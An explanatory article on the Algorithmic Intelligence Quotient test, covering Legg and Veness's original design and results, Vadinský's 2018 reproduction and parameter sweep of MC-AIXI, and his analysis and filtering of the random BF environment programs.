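# Vadinský's 2018 reproduction of the Legg–Veness AIQ intelligence test

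## How the AIQ test turns a definition of intelligence into a score

The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) test scores an artificial agent by the average reward it earns across thousands of short, randomly generated programs. Shane Legg and Joel Veness introduced the test in 2011. Ondřej Vadinský's *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) repeated their original experiments. It reproduced most of the results but found different scores for the strongest agent, MC-AIXI, and a different effect from giving agents more actions to choose from.

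### The definition behind the test

The test approximates a mathematical definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence, which equates intelligence with an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this precise, they used the standard set-up of reinforcement learning. In each cycle, an agent (anything that chooses actions) sends an action to an environment, which returns an observation and a numerical reward. One of their examples is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up, sees the coins land, and keeps them if the guess was right. Always guessing one head is the best policy if the coins are fair, but it may not be if they are heavily biased, and a good player would notice this after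 some rounds and switch.

Universal intelligence, their formal measure, adds up an agent's success in every computable environment, with a weight on each:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, again given the whole history.
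- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. An environment may involve chance, so long as a program can calculate the odds.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, summed over an endless future.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference machine, which is in effect a programming language.
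- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one that needs 20 bits.

The weights must be unequal, because equal weights on infinitely many environments cannot sum to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Ordinary IQ tests also rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person answers 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well under the formula, since simple patterns carry most of the weight.

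The weight depends on how complex the environment is, not on how hard it is. Legg and Hutter imagine a complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its weight is tiny because its description is long, yet even an agent that does nothing gets the maximum score there.

A narrow specialist scores badly on this measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn a high reward in the chess environment, but chess takes many bits to describe, so it carries little weight, and Deep Blue is useless in nearly all the simpler environments. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible universal intelligence. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, weights each by simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected future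 reward.

Nobody can calculate the formula, however. To find $K(\mu)$, one would have to run every program shorter than the shortest one known to produce $\mu$ and check whether any of them also produces it. Some of those programs run forever, and no general procedure can tell which (this is the halting problem). Finding a short program therefore puts an upper limit on $K(\mu)$ but doesn't prove that no shorter one exists. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, also attribute the measure's incomputability to the halting problem, and they object that the formula ignores computing time. Two agents that choose the same actions get the same score even if one of them would need unlimited time to choose. Legg and Hutter accepted that they had written a definition and left the practical test for later.

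### From the definition to a test

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built the AIQ test by replacing each part of the formula that a computer cannot calculate.

They began with the complexity term. Instead of listing environments and working out how complex each one is, they generate programs at random, bit by bit, until a program ends, and let each program serve as an environment. The chance of drawing a particular program of length $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$, since every bit has to come out right and each has a one-in-two chance of doing so. The weighting is thus already present in how often a program turns up. Suppose one environment has a 3-bit program and another a 5-bit program. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32, and in random draws the 3-bit program appears four times as often as the 5-bit one. A plain average over the draws counts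 it four times as heavily, as it should. Multiplying by the weights again would make the ratio sixteen to one. This is why the factor $2^{-\ell}$ disappears from the AIQ formula:

$$\mathrm{AIQ}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N k}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_{i,j}$$

Here $N$ is the number of sampled programs, $k$ is the number of cycles per program (the episode length), and $r_{i,j}$ is the reward that agent $\pi$ receives in cycle $j$ of program $i$. These rewards come from actual runs and replace the exact expectations in the definition. An agent's AIQ score is its average reward per cycle, averaged over all the programs.

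The swap changes the weighting slightly. Many programs can compute the same environment. The original formula counts only the shortest, whereas under random sampling all of them add to the environment's weight, though the shortest still contributes most. Legg and Veness also no longer know how complex a given environment is, because they have only the length of one program that computes it. In return, they save an enormous amount of computing. The C-test, an earlier intelligence test that did calculate complexities, had to run over 2 trillion programs to determine the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. Schaul and colleagues similarly proposed sampling environments, but from a space of games.

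The test also handles rewards differently from the definition. The definition allows only environments whose rewards total at most 1, and there is no practical way to check whether a random program will stay within that limit if it runs forever. The usual solution in reinforcement learning is discounting, which makes each later reward count for a little less. Legg and Veness decided against it because it gives the least weight to the late cycles, when the agent has learned the most. At a discount of 5% per cycle, a reward 100 cycles away keeps about 0.6% of its value, and they wanted episodes of up to 100,000 cycles. Instead, they keep every reward within fixed bounds, stop each episode after a set number of cycles, and count all cycles equally. This lowers a slow learner's score, because the cycles it spends learning count toward its average.

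The halting problem arises again when the programs run. Legg and Veness limit each program to 1,000 computation steps per cycle and discard any program that exceeds this limit in any cycle. For a test, it makes little difference whether a program would run for ever or only far too long. About 90% of programs stay within the limit.

### The reference machine

All of this presupposes a programming language in which to generate the programs, and the choice matters, because it settles which environments count as simple. In a language built around lists, for example, environments that involve lists have short programs and so turn up often. Whether any choice can be neutral is a matter of dispute. Legg and Veness picked a very small language, Urban Müller's BF, in which random strings of symbols easily make valid programs. A BF program works on a tape of cells, each holding a number, with a pointer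 that marks the current cell. The version in the AIQ test has ten instructions:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `+` | add one to the current cell |
| `-` | subtract one from the current cell |
| `>` | move the pointer one cell to the right |
| `<` | move the pointer one cell to the left |
| `,` | read an action from the input tape into the current cell |
| `.` | write the current cell to the output tape |
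| `[` | start a loop if the current cell is not zero |
| `]` | return to the start of the loop |
| `%` | put a random symbol in the current cell |
| `#` | end the program |

In each cycle, the machine places the agent's action and a history of its earlier actions on the input tape, then runs the program. The first symbol the program writes becomes the reward, rescaled to lie between -100 and +100, and the next becomes the observation. If the program tries to write any more, the machine ends the cycle. Legg and Veness added the `%` instruction so that some environments would involve chance.

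The cells hold a limited range of values, which wrap around at the ends. The default setting, BF 5, has five symbols, 0 to 4, so adding one to 4 gives 0. The agent has five actions to match. Legg and Veness also throw out programs that lack either a read or a write instruction, and they strip some obviously pointless code, such as a `+` followed directly by a `-`.

Each program also has a random bit at the front that determines whether all its rewards are negated. This sets the zero of the scale at the expected score of an agent that ignores rewards, such as one that acts at random or always presses the same button. Whatever such an agent gains in one version of a program, it can expect to lose in the other. For example, the program `,>.#` reads the action, moves to the next cell and writes whatever is there. If the tape starts out full of zeros, as it does in ordinary BF, the reward is -100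 in every cycle, whatever the agent does. With the sign flipped, it is +100 in every cycle, so the two versions cancel.

### A worked example

The program `,+.#` is about as simple as an environment in the test can be. Vadinský's second paper of 2018, subtitled *Using Semantic Analysis to Improve Environments in the AIQ Test*, lists it among the programs whose reward depends trivially on the action. It reads the action, adds one and writes the result as the reward. On BF 5, if the five symbols map evenly onto the scale from -100 to +100, the rewards are these:

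| Action | Symbol written | Reward | Reward when negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | -50 | +50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | +50 | -50 |
| 3 | 4 | +100 | -100 |
| 4 | 0 | -100 | +100 |

An agent can average more than 0 across the plain and negated versions only if it responds to the rewards. A random agent picks each action a fifth of the time and averages 0 in both versions. An agent that always picks action 3 gets +100 per cycle in the plain version and -100 in the negated one, averaging 0. An agent that has learned the rule picks action 3 in the plain version and action 4 in the negated one, and gets +100 per cycle in both.

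Actual scores stay below 100 even here, because learning takes time. Suppose an agent acts at random for its first 100 cycles and then always chooses the best action. It averages about 90 over an episode of 1,000 cycles and about 99.9 over 100,000. If it keeps taking a random action one time in ten, as many simple learning agents do to explore, it cannot average more than about 90, however long the episode lasts.

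### The agents and the first results

Legg and Veness tried the test on six agents, most of them textbook methods:

- **Random** chooses every action with equal probability.
- **Freq** chooses the action with the best average reward so far, ignores observations, and tries a random action a fixed fraction of the time.
- **Q(0)** is basic Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward that follows each action after each observation.
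- **Q(λ)** is Q-learning that also passes each new reward back to the choices made shortly before it.
- **HLQ(λ)** is a version of Q(λ) that sets its own learning rate, the size of the correction it makes after each reward.
- **MC-AIXI** is a practical approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans ahead with it.

Hutter and Legg introduced HLQ(λ) in *Temporal Difference Updating without a Learning Rate* (2008). On a small grid-world task, it did modestly better than ordinary Q(λ), even after they spent considerable time tuning the latter. MC-AIXI is the most elaborate of the six. Veness, Ng and colleagues introduced it in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), which approximates AIXI's learning and planning separately. The agent learns to predict the next observation and reward from its most recent history, using context tree weighting. To plan, it uses those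 predictions to simulate many possible futures and takes the action with the best average outcome.

None of the six is a neural network. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) later ran the test on two deep reinforcement learning methods. With enough training, both reached top scores comparable to Q-learning's, but the differences were large in short episodes.

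For the original comparison, Legg and Veness used BF 5 and sampled 10,000 programs per test, with fewer for MC-AIXI because it needs far more computing time. They tried a range of settings for each agent and kept the best. To reduce noise in the averages, they used stratified sampling, which takes more samples from the kinds of program where scores vary most, and ran each program twice, once with negation and once without.

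Random scored 0, as expected. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the other agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness had expected, which was Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI from lowest to highest. The chart in the published paper (Legg and Veness, 2013) has a scale running only from 35 to 60, so all the learning agents' scores, at every episode length, fall within 25 points. Shorter episodes lowered every score and left the order of the simpler agents unchanged, but MC-AIXI lost its lead. Its model of the world is slow to learn, and attempts to modify MC-AIXI so that it also scored well in short episodes failed.

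Legg and Veness then varied the power of MC-AIXI directly, in episodes of 50,000 cycles. Simulating more futures before each action consistently raised its score. Increasing its context depth, which is how much recent history it takes into account, seemed to help only up to a depth of 8. The error bars were too wide to confirm that plateau, and Legg and Veness suggested that a deeper context might help only in longer episodes.

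The agents ranked in the expected order, which is encouraging but limited evidence that the test measures intelligence. That order was expected partly because of the theory behind the test, since MC-AIXI imitates the agent that the theory defines as optimal. Legg and Veness conceded that an experiment can confirm that the theoretical model behaves as expected when approximated, but not that a test of intelligence is correct.

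Their other main claim was that the results seemed fairly robust to minor changes in the reference machine. They repeated the tests with 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, gave the observations more cells, and swapped the order of reward and observation on the output tape. The results were "qualitatively the same", although all the agents learned more slowly with larger sets of actions and observations. Raising the limit on computation steps had no measurable effect. They found it somewhat encouraging that BF was the first and only reference machine they had tried. But they published no scores for any of these variants. Vadinský (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, observed that their paper mentions its experiments only briefly and without much detail, and that anyone trying to improve the test needs concrete results for comparison.

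## What happened when the experiments were repeated

Vadinský ran three experiments. The first used the default five-symbol machine, BF 5. The second changed the number of symbols, and with it the number of actions, to 2, 10 and 20. The third kept five symbols but varied the length of observations from one to three cells. The simpler agents scored almost exactly as they had in 2011, and longer observations made no significant difference. MC-AIXI's scores and the effect of adding actions differed from the 2011 results.

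Vadinský generated new samples of environment programs, so a match with the original would show that the first results did not depend on the particular programs sampled. Every experiment used episodes of 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 cycles. He tested five configurations of each agent, each a different choice of values for settings such as how often the agent explores, and used the same configurations for every version of the machine. For MC-AIXI he also searched 840 configurations on the default machine.

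Most of the numbers come from slides for a talk Vadinský gave in December 2016, two months before he submitted the journal paper, so the published figures may differ slightly. The conclusions in the paper's abstract match those in the talk.

### The default settings

Vadinský compared each agent's best score at each episode length with the original score. A positive difference means the agent did better in the repeat, and the ± figure is the confidence interval.

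| Episode length | Freq | Q(0) | Q(λ) | HLQ(λ) | MC-AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cycles | -0.1 ± 0.6 | 0.0 ± 0.6 | -0.3 ± 0.6 | -0.5 ± 0.6 | +3.5 ± 1.8 |
| 3,000 cycles | +0.2 ± 0.6 | -0.2 ± 0.6 | 0.0 ± 0.6 | -0.3 ± 0.7 | +2.5 ± 1.6 |
| 10,000 cycles | -0.3 ± 0.6 | -1.2 ± 0.6 | -0.9 ± 0.7 | -0.9 ± 0.6 | -0.1 ± 1.9 |
| 30,000 cycles | -0.4 ± 0.7 | -1.1 ± 0.7 | -1.4 ± 0.7 | -1.4 ± 0.7 | -1.6 ± 1.7 |
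| 100,000 cycles | -1.0 ± 0.7 | -1.1 ± 0.7 | -1.0 ± 0.7 | -1.1 ± 0.7 | -4.3 ± 1.8 |

None of the four simpler agents' scores changed by more than 1.4 points, which is small even compared with the 25-point range that all the learning agents' scores fell within in the original chart.

Chance does not explain all of the small differences. At 1,000 and 3,000 cycles, all eight differences lie within their confidence intervals. From 10,000 cycles upward, all twelve are negative, and ten are larger than the interval. The new sample of programs may be the reason. If it contained slightly fewer programs from which an agent can learn to earn reward, all four agents would score slightly lower, with the largest drops in long episodes, where they have had time to learn. Vadinský described these differences as significant but small, and the order of the agents by highest score did not change.

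MC-AIXI scored higher than in the original experiments in short episodes, about the same at 10,000 cycles, and 4.3 points lower at 100,000. HLQ(λ), originally second, scored only 1.1 points lower at that length, so MC-AIXI's lead over it shrank by about 3 points. The intervals for MC-AIXI are nearly three times as wide as those for the other agents, but the differences at 1,000, 3,000 and 100,000 cycles are too large to fall within them.

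The gain in short episodes is interesting because Legg and Veness had tried to make MC-AIXI score well there and failed. Some of the gain may come from choosing the best of many noisy scores, which tends to pick out lucky ones. The same bias should also have raised the score at 100,000 cycles, so the shortfall there is harder to dismiss.

Vadinský attributed the differences to the unknown settings of the original MC-AIXI runs. Legg and Veness did not publish the full configuration behind the scores in their comparison. This explanation is plausible, because changing the settings can move MC-AIXI's score by far more than 4 points. But it remains a guess, because without the original values nobody can rerun the same agent and see whether the gap closes. The new program sample or some difference in the software could also be the cause.

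### Longer observations

A BF 5 environment can send five different observations with one observation cell, 25 with two, and 125 with three. More cells should therefore make the environments harder for Q-learning, because its table of estimates has one entry for each combination of action and observation and can grow from 25 entries to 625.

Neither the average scores nor their standard deviations differed significantly between the three versions. The order of the agents stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, which the change affected somewhat. Vadinský counted this as agreement with the original. Legg and Veness had reported that extra observation cells slowed learning, so if anything, his agents handled them better than the original ones did.

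One possible reason is that few programs put anything useful in the extra cells, in which case an agent would rarely encounter most of the 625 combinations. Also, a fifth of the configurations used Freq, which ignores observations and so could not show an effect. Vadinský listed the role of observations among the open questions about interpreting the test.

### More actions

The repeat's results differed from the original's when the number of symbols increased. Every agent except Freq scored lower, MC-AIXI's score fell the most, and the order of the agents changed. The drop in the overall average was significant only for BF 20, the largest machine, which differed significantly from BF 2, BF 5 and BF 10. Those three did not differ significantly from one another.

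In his abstract, Vadinský called this result "contrary to the original results", which is only partly right. Legg and Veness had said that larger action and observation spaces made all the agents learn more slowly. Since the cycles spent learning count toward the average, slower learning must lower the score at any fixed episode length. For example, an agent might get no reward until it has learned and 100 per cycle afterwards. If a larger set of actions lengthens its learning phase from 100 cycles to 400, its score drops from 90 to 60 in an episode of 1,000 cycles, but only from 99.9 to 99.6 in one of 100,000. Falling scores are therefore consistent with the original paper, and to be expected from it, at least in short episodes.

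The new finding is that the agents' ranking changed. Legg and Veness called their results with 2, 10 and 20 symbols "qualitatively the same" as with 5, which seems to rule out a different ranking. The results for Freq also conflict with their statement that learning times increased for all agents.

It is unclear why Freq held up. It has the least to learn, since it keeps one average per action, or 20 numbers on BF 20. Q-learning's table has up to 400 entries there, because the extra symbols serve as observations as well as actions. But table size cannot be the whole explanation, because Q-learning handled a table of up to 625 entries when Vadinský lengthened the observations.

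Vadinský suggested that the configurations were "too fine-tuned for BF 5". This could happen with the exploration rate, for example. An agent that acts at random one time in ten will randomly try any particular action about once every 50 cycles if it has five actions, but only once every 200 cycles if it has twenty. With a rate that works well on BF 5, the agent may not find its best action for much of an episode on BF 20. Other settings could have similar problems.

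If this is correct, the new ranking reflects the settings more than the agents, and a fresh search for good settings on BF 20 might restore the old order. Both papers could then be right. Legg and Veness ran "similar tests" on the other machines, which could mean that they searched for the best settings again each time, whereas Vadinský carried his over. Legg and Veness published no scores or settings for those tests, and Vadinský's large search for MC-AIXI settings covered only the default machine, so the question remains open.

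Either way, the result limits how scores can be used. If someone tunes an agent on BF 5 and then compares it with another agent on BF 20, the comparison may be measuring how well the tuning carried over.

### 840 versions of MC-AIXI

Vadinský's search for good MC-AIXI settings became a study of its own. He varied five things:

- **Simulations:** the agent imagined either 50 or 100 possible futures before each action.
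- **Context depth:** the amount of recent history it used for prediction was 8, 16 or 32.
- **Planning horizon:** it looked between one and five cycles ahead.
- **Exploration:** it acted at random either at a constant rate of 5% to 20%, or at a rate that started between 80% and 95% and then decayed.
- **Speed of decay:** where the rate decayed, the factor that shrank it took six values from 0.3 (very fast) to 0.995 (slow).

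There are 840 combinations of settings, 720 with decaying exploration and 120 with a constant rate. Every setting had a statistically significant effect on the score. Vadinský used regression trees to find out which settings mattered most. A regression tree divides the combinations into two groups at whichever setting best separates high scores from low ones, then divides each group the same way. For episodes of 100,000 cycles, his tree ends in nine groups and accounts for 81.5% of the variation in scores.

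The planning horizon made the biggest difference. The 168 configurations that looked only one cycle ahead averaged 39.8, against 49.5 for the 672 that looked further. This split accounts for 43% of the variation. An agent with a horizon of one picks the action with the best expected immediate reward, so it never accepts a poor reward now to get a better one later. Most of the benefit came from looking more than one cycle ahead, since the tree never splits again on whether the agent looked two cycles ahead or five.

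Exploration came next. These are the average scores at 100,000 cycles:

| Planning horizon | Constant exploration | Decaying exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle | 31.9 | 41.1 |
| 2 to 5 cycles | 42.5 | 50.6 |

Random actions directly explain much of the gap between the columns. The constant exploration rates averaged 12.5%, and random actions earn roughly nothing on this test. An agent that would otherwise score 50.6 should therefore drop to about 44 if it acts at random an eighth of the time, and the configurations with longer horizons averaged 42.5. So at those horizons, constant exploration lowers scores mainly because the agent keeps acting at random throughout the test.

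In episodes of 1,000 cycles, the speed at which exploration decayed mattered more than anything else. Configurations whose exploration decayed slowly or not at all averaged 30.6, and the rest averaged 36.9. If an exploration rate starts at 95% and is multiplied by 0.995 every cycle, it stays above 1% for about 900 cycles, nearly the whole episode. With a factor of 0.3, it falls below 1% after four cycles. The way MC-AIXI explores may therefore also contribute to its weakness in short episodes, which Legg and Veness blamed on the slow learning of its world model.

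Legg and Veness had left open whether a context depth above 8 improves scores in episodes longer than 50,000 cycles. In the sweep, at 100,000 cycles, greater depth helped only when the agent looked ahead but kept exploring at a rate of 15% or 20%. Among the configurations that looked ahead and let their exploration decay, those with a depth of 8 averaged 51.9 and those with a depth of 16 or 32 averaged 50.0. Greater depth might still help in longer episodes.

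In the original experiments, more simulations consistently raised the score. Vadinský went no higher than 100 simulations, and Legg and Veness may have used more, which could explain the missing 4.3 points. The sweep only weakly supports this explanation. Going from 50 to 100 simulations had a detectable effect, but it was too small to appear in the regression tree. To account for the gap, the original agent would probably have needed far more than 100 simulations, or some other advantage as well.

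### Settings against agents

The average scores of the nine groups range from 26.8 to 51.9. The worst group combined a horizon of one with constant exploration and a deep context, while the best used a longer horizon, decaying exploration and a context depth of 8. The scores of this single agent's individual configurations must therefore span at least 25 points. In the original chart, the best scores of five different agents, across all episode lengths, also fall within a range of about 25 points.

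A badly configured MC-AIXI can score well below a well-configured Freq, although MC-AIXI should rank highest according to the theory behind the test. Vadinský noted "pronounced differences" among configurations and "lesser differences" among the agents' overall results, and he concluded that researchers should report results statistically. A single best score doesn't show how much tuning it took to find. Two teams that put different effort into tuning could easily disagree about which of two agents is more intelligent.

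The small gaps between agents may mean that the agents are similar in ability, or that the test is too easy to separate them. Vadinský suspected the second, writing that the test setting "may not yet be sufficiently complex". Later work on the test gives his explanation some support but does not settle the question. *Vyhodnocení agentů hlubokého Q-učení pomocí testu algoritmického IQ*, a Czech thesis, tested deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. The deep agents ranked best by final score, but the thesis could not show that they were any better than basic Q-learning on the current version of the test. Two different network designs did not differ significantly either.

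Štipl provides more direct evidence in a June 2026 thesis, *Analýza obtížnosti prostředí v testu algoritmického IQ*, which measured how hard it is to find a solution to each of 5,715 environments. Those of below-median difficulty determine 70% of the AIQ score. If most of an agent's score comes from easy environments, a more capable agent has little room to pull ahead.

### What it costs to run

This search takes a great deal of computing. Testing one configuration of one agent on 10,000 programs, with 100,000 cycles per program, takes a billion cycles. MC-AIXI needs much more computing in each cycle. Even with only 1,000 programs, an MC-AIXI agent that runs 100 simulations before each action would run 10 billion simulations. Vadinský's sweep required 4,200 scores, one for each of the 840 configurations at each of the five episode lengths, and he ran his experiments on Czech national research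 computing facilities.

This is why the sweep covered one agent on one machine. It also biases the test in favour of fast agents. The AIQ formula does not include computing time, but a fast agent is easier to tune, so its best published score is more likely to be close to the best it can do.

The original software did unnecessary work by running a separate test for each episode length, although the first 1,000 cycles of a longer episode can serve as a 1,000-cycle episode. Vadinský's journal paper introduced a function that saves the results every 1,000 cycles, as he explains in his follow-up paper on the environment programs. One run of 100,000 cycles then yields the scores for all the shorter lengths. The five separate lengths add up to 144,000 cycles, so the function should save about 31% of the work. Vadinský reported an actual saving of 30% in his 2018 doctoral thesis, *An Analysis of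 the Presumptions of Intelligent Behaviour of Computer Systems*. A further extension runs the test in rounds and stops when the accumulated rewards have converged. It cut the remaining time by more than 40% without making the estimates less precise.

The saved results also show how quickly an agent approaches its final score, because they give 100 points on its learning curve where the original test gave five. In the thesis, Vadinský found that measures of this convergence and of the agents' reaction times can distinguish agents whose AIQ scores are nearly the same.

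## What the random test environments contain, and what changes when they are filtered

Some agents in these experiments are far more elaborate than others, but their scores are close, partly because of the programs that serve as environments. Vadinský analysed these programs in his AGI 2018 conference paper, a follow-up to the journal paper in which he had proposed the analysis. At least a sixth of the programs give purely random rewards, and in about another third the reward depends on the agent's action in a trivial way. He removed most of the random programs and some pointless code, which raised scores by roughly ten points.

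### Counting programs by what they do

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had warned in 2010 that some environments are non-discriminative, meaning that they cannot tell agents apart, and had argued for a different class of environments. Vadinský wanted to know how common such programs are in the AIQ test. He took a sample of 200,000 programs for BF 5, generated by the original software. That is far too many to read, so he searched them for patterns. For random rewards, the method goes like this:

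1. Name a behaviour, in this case "the agent's reward is always random".
2. Describe code that produces it. One form is `a%p.z#`, where `%` puts a random symbol in the current cell and `.` writes that symbol as the reward. The letters stand for stretches of other code. `a` must not write anything, end the program or leave a loop open, `p` may contain only `+` and `-`, and `z` can be anything.
3. Turn the description into a regular expression, which is a search pattern for text. Vadinský's example is `^[^\[\.]*%[\+\-]*\..*#`. It matches any program that reaches a `%` before any `[` or `.`, and then has nothing but `+` and `-` before the first `.`.
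4. Count the programs that match.

The `+` and `-` after the `%` make no difference because cell values wrap around, so adding or subtracting one from a random symbol gives another equally random one. A simple program of this kind is `%.,#`, which outputs a random reward and only then reads the agent's action. It satisfies the rule that every program must contain a read instruction, but the action has no effect.

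The counts are estimates, and most are probably too low, because many different pieces of code can produce the same behaviour. The program `%>,<.#` also pays a random reward: it reads the action into a neighbouring cell, then returns to the random symbol and writes that. The pattern above misses it. Extra patterns catch more cases but never all of them, and regular expressions cannot check every condition, especially when loops sit inside other loops. Vadinský therefore advised treating each figure as "at least about" so many per cent. These are the main ones:

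| What the program does or contains | Example | Share of programs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is always random | `%.,#` | about 17% |
| Reward always depends trivially on the action | `,+.#` | about 34% |
| Reward sometimes depends trivially on the action | `+[,.>]%.<#` | about 11% |
| A certain action triggers a more complex process | `,[>++<[+]]>.#` | at most about 50% |
| A loop that never runs | | about 13% |
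| Code overwritten before it matters | `,.,+%#` | about 74% |

The classes overlap, so their shares add up to far more than 100%. For example, `%+.,#` has a random reward and contains a pointless `+`. Samples for other versions of the machine gave similar results.

About 76% of the programs contain the `%` instruction, which introduces randomness, but in most of them it does not make the reward entirely random. The observation is always random in about 5%, which can mislead an agent that looks for meaning in it.

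### What an agent can earn

These shares imply that no agent can average above about 83 on the AIQ scale, which nominally runs to 100, although Vadinský did not calculate this ceiling. Random rewards average 0 whatever the agent does, so an agent that earned +100 in every cycle of all the remaining programs would score 0.17 × 0 + 0.83 × 100 = 83.

The real ceiling must be lower, because many of the other programs do not offer +100 in every cycle either. One example from the table is `,[>++<[+]]>.#` when the tape starts full of zeros. If the agent chooses action 0, the program skips the loop and writes a 0, which is a reward of -100. Any other action starts the loop, which puts a 2 in the next cell, and the program writes that 2, for a reward of 0. An agent can therefore earn at most 0 per cycle in the plain version and +100 in the negated one, an average of 50.

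Programs with noisy rewards can have a still lower limit. The program `%[.],+.#` draws a random symbol and gives it as the reward unless it is 0. The agent's action affects the reward only when the symbol is 0, which happens in one cycle out of five. Even perfect play earns an average of 20 across the two versions. Vadinský thought such programs useful for testing whether an agent can learn from noisy feedback, but they lower its score even if it learns everything it can. They are rare in the sample, and he did not settle how to include them in the overall score.

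The trivial programs help explain why Freq, the simplest learning agent, does so well. In a program such as `,+.#`, one action is always best and the observations are irrelevant, so Freq's method is enough. An agent that mastered the trivial programs and earned nothing on the others would score about 34. The best agents in the original chart score less than 30 points higher.

No program can have a reward that is both always random and always determined by the action, so these two classes together cover about 51% of the sample. So in at least half of the programs, an elaborate agent can outperform Freq only by finding the best action sooner. Not all of the other programs are hard. Vadinský noted that programs in which an action triggers a further process can test complex behaviour, but his own example, the one with a best average of 50, does not, because a single fixed action is best in each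 version and Freq can find it.

### Removing pointless code

Most of the programs are also simpler than they look. For example, `,.,+%#` reads the action and writes it as the reward. It then reads again, adds one, and replaces the result with a random symbol, but it never writes that symbol, so `,.#` would give the same rewards.

Some code never runs. A BF loop ends only when the current cell is zero and starts only when it is nonzero, so a loop directly after another loop can never start. About 9% of programs are certain to try to write more symbols than the test allows, which ends the cycle and makes the rest of the program irrelevant. A further 22% may do this, depending on the run. About 2% contain a never-ending loop that the original software failed to remove.

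Pointless code makes the programs harder to analyse and their length a poor guide to their complexity. It does not change the rewards or distort the weighting, which depends on how often a behaviour appears in the sample.

The original software removed pointless code from each program in a single pass, but a deletion can create more. Deleting `+-` from `++--`, for example, leaves another `+-`. Vadinský first modified the software to repeat the clean-up. This barely changed the sample, and the differences in scores were negligible.

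He then added clean-up patterns based on his analysis. The share of programs with overwritten code fell from 74% to 23%, and the share that pointlessly modified a random symbol fell from 36% to 2%. Much of the remaining unnecessary code was hard to remove safely. Each `,` moves the machine one place along the input tape, so deleting a pointless one can change what the next one reads. Vadinský also left in loops that never run. They are easy to spot because they begin with `][`, but a regular expression cannot reliably find where such a loop ends if it contains other loops.

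A clean-up that only shortens programs should not affect scores. To check this, Vadinský tested agents on the cleaned programs, using the settings from his earlier experiments, and compared their scores with those on the original sample. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the average scores differed by 1.5 ± 0.3 points. This difference is small, but too consistent across the 25 agent configurations to be random variation between them.

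Vadinský concluded that the extended clean-up had changed the "quality" of the environments, possibly making them better for distinguishing between agents. He recommended using the extended clean-up but warned against comparing the new scores directly with old ones. He did not establish how it changes the environments. The software already discards some programs that ignore the agent, and it may detect more of them once the code is clean. Chance differences in the new sample could also contribute, although repeating the original clean-up also involved a new sample and made almost no difference.

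### Filtering out random rewards

Vadinský's second repair discards programs that match his patterns for random rewards. It works best on programs already cleaned of pointless code, because the patterns do not cover variants that contain it. With both repairs in place, the share of programs with random rewards, which are useless for the test, fell from 17% to 4%. Trivial programs mostly took their place, rising from 34% to 41%, so the filter did little to make the test harder.

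At 100,000 cycles, filtering raised the average score by 8.7 points compared with cleaning alone. The increases were somewhat smaller in shorter episodes. Vadinský took the higher scores as evidence that the filter works, because random rewards artificially lower every agent's score.

Most of this gain comes from having fewer programs with random rewards. If their share falls from 17% to 4%, the share of programs in which an agent can earn something rises from 83% to 96%. Every score should then rise by about 16%, for example from 50 to 58 or from 55 to 64. Because the increase is proportional, it also explains the smaller gains in shorter episodes, where scores start lower.

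The same arithmetic suggests that the filter does little to widen the gaps between agents, since a gap of 3 points would grow to about 3.5. The published test statistic also implies that the gains of the 25 configurations had a standard deviation of only about half a point, so nearly all the scores rose by a similar amount. Vadinský tested whether scores rose, which can happen without the agents moving apart, but he called the filter an improvement in discriminative power. The filter's clearest benefit is that the test uses less computing time on programs that provide no information about the agent.

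Another option is to change the weights of the environments. Štipl's proposed score, d-AIQ, sorts them into 13 levels of difficulty and gives each level the same weight, about 7.7%. He measured difficulty by the length of a solution and the computing time it needs. He tested 14 agents using two different languages for writing the solutions, and d-AIQ separated the agents significantly better than the original score in only one of the two languages. Too many easy programs may therefore be only part of the reason the agents score so close together.

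The test now has several scales, so scores from different versions can't be compared directly. If the 1.5-point difference was an increase, as Vadinský's interpretation suggests, the two repairs together add about 10 points at 100,000 cycles, enough for a mediocre agent tested on the filtered programs to appear to beat a good one tested in 2011.

### Deep reinforcement learning on the test

*Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, the 2024 paper by Vadinský and Zeman, used the cleaned and filtered programs, so its scores are on the new scale. Its two deep learning agents, Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), use policy gradients. A policy-gradient agent directly adjusts the probabilities of its actions, making an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected, whereas Q-learning estimates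 how good each action is. VPG is the basic form. PPO, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, also limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour.

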